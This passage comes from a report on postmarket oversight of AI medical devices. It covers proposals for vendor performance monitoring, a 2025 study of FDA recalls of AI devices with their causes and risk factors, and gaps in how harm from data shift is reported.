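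The association wants vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance against set measures and telling users the results. It also asks the FDA to leave exempt decision-support software out of any monitoring standards, because hospitals sometimes build such tools for only a few months' use. That concern is reasonable for short projects, but a permanent risk score could then go unchecked by the FDA both before and after sale. Accreditation doesn't yet fill this gap. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible AI use in June 2026 that covers monitoring, but it is voluntary.

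### What recalls reveal

Recalls are a public record of devices that failed after sale, but a poor measure of decline in a model's performance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) used FDA data from November 2024 and found 182 recalls of the 60 AI devices mentioned earlier. Makers attributed 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delays or loss of function, and 27 to physical or biochemical hazards. Many of these devices are machines with some AI in them, so a recall may have nothing to do with the model. At the end of the study, 108 recalls remained unresolved, 20 of them for more than three years.

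About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may be because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. An analysis that accounted for length of follow-up still found the highest risk early on, with 3.4% of devices having their first recall in the first year and another 4.8% over the following four years.

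Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% CI 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too soon. Large companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault. The researchers relied on public summaries to check for validation, so they may have missed tests of some devices.

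The study has no category for recalls caused by a model's performance declining as patients or practice changed. It also excluded software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so a company could retrain a failing model without appearing in the data. According to the American Hospital Association, the FDA's system for reporting harm has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but it also lacks one for a shift between the training data and current patients. ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track AI devices in use, and ECRI is looking for hospitals to help design the method, according to Health Data Management.
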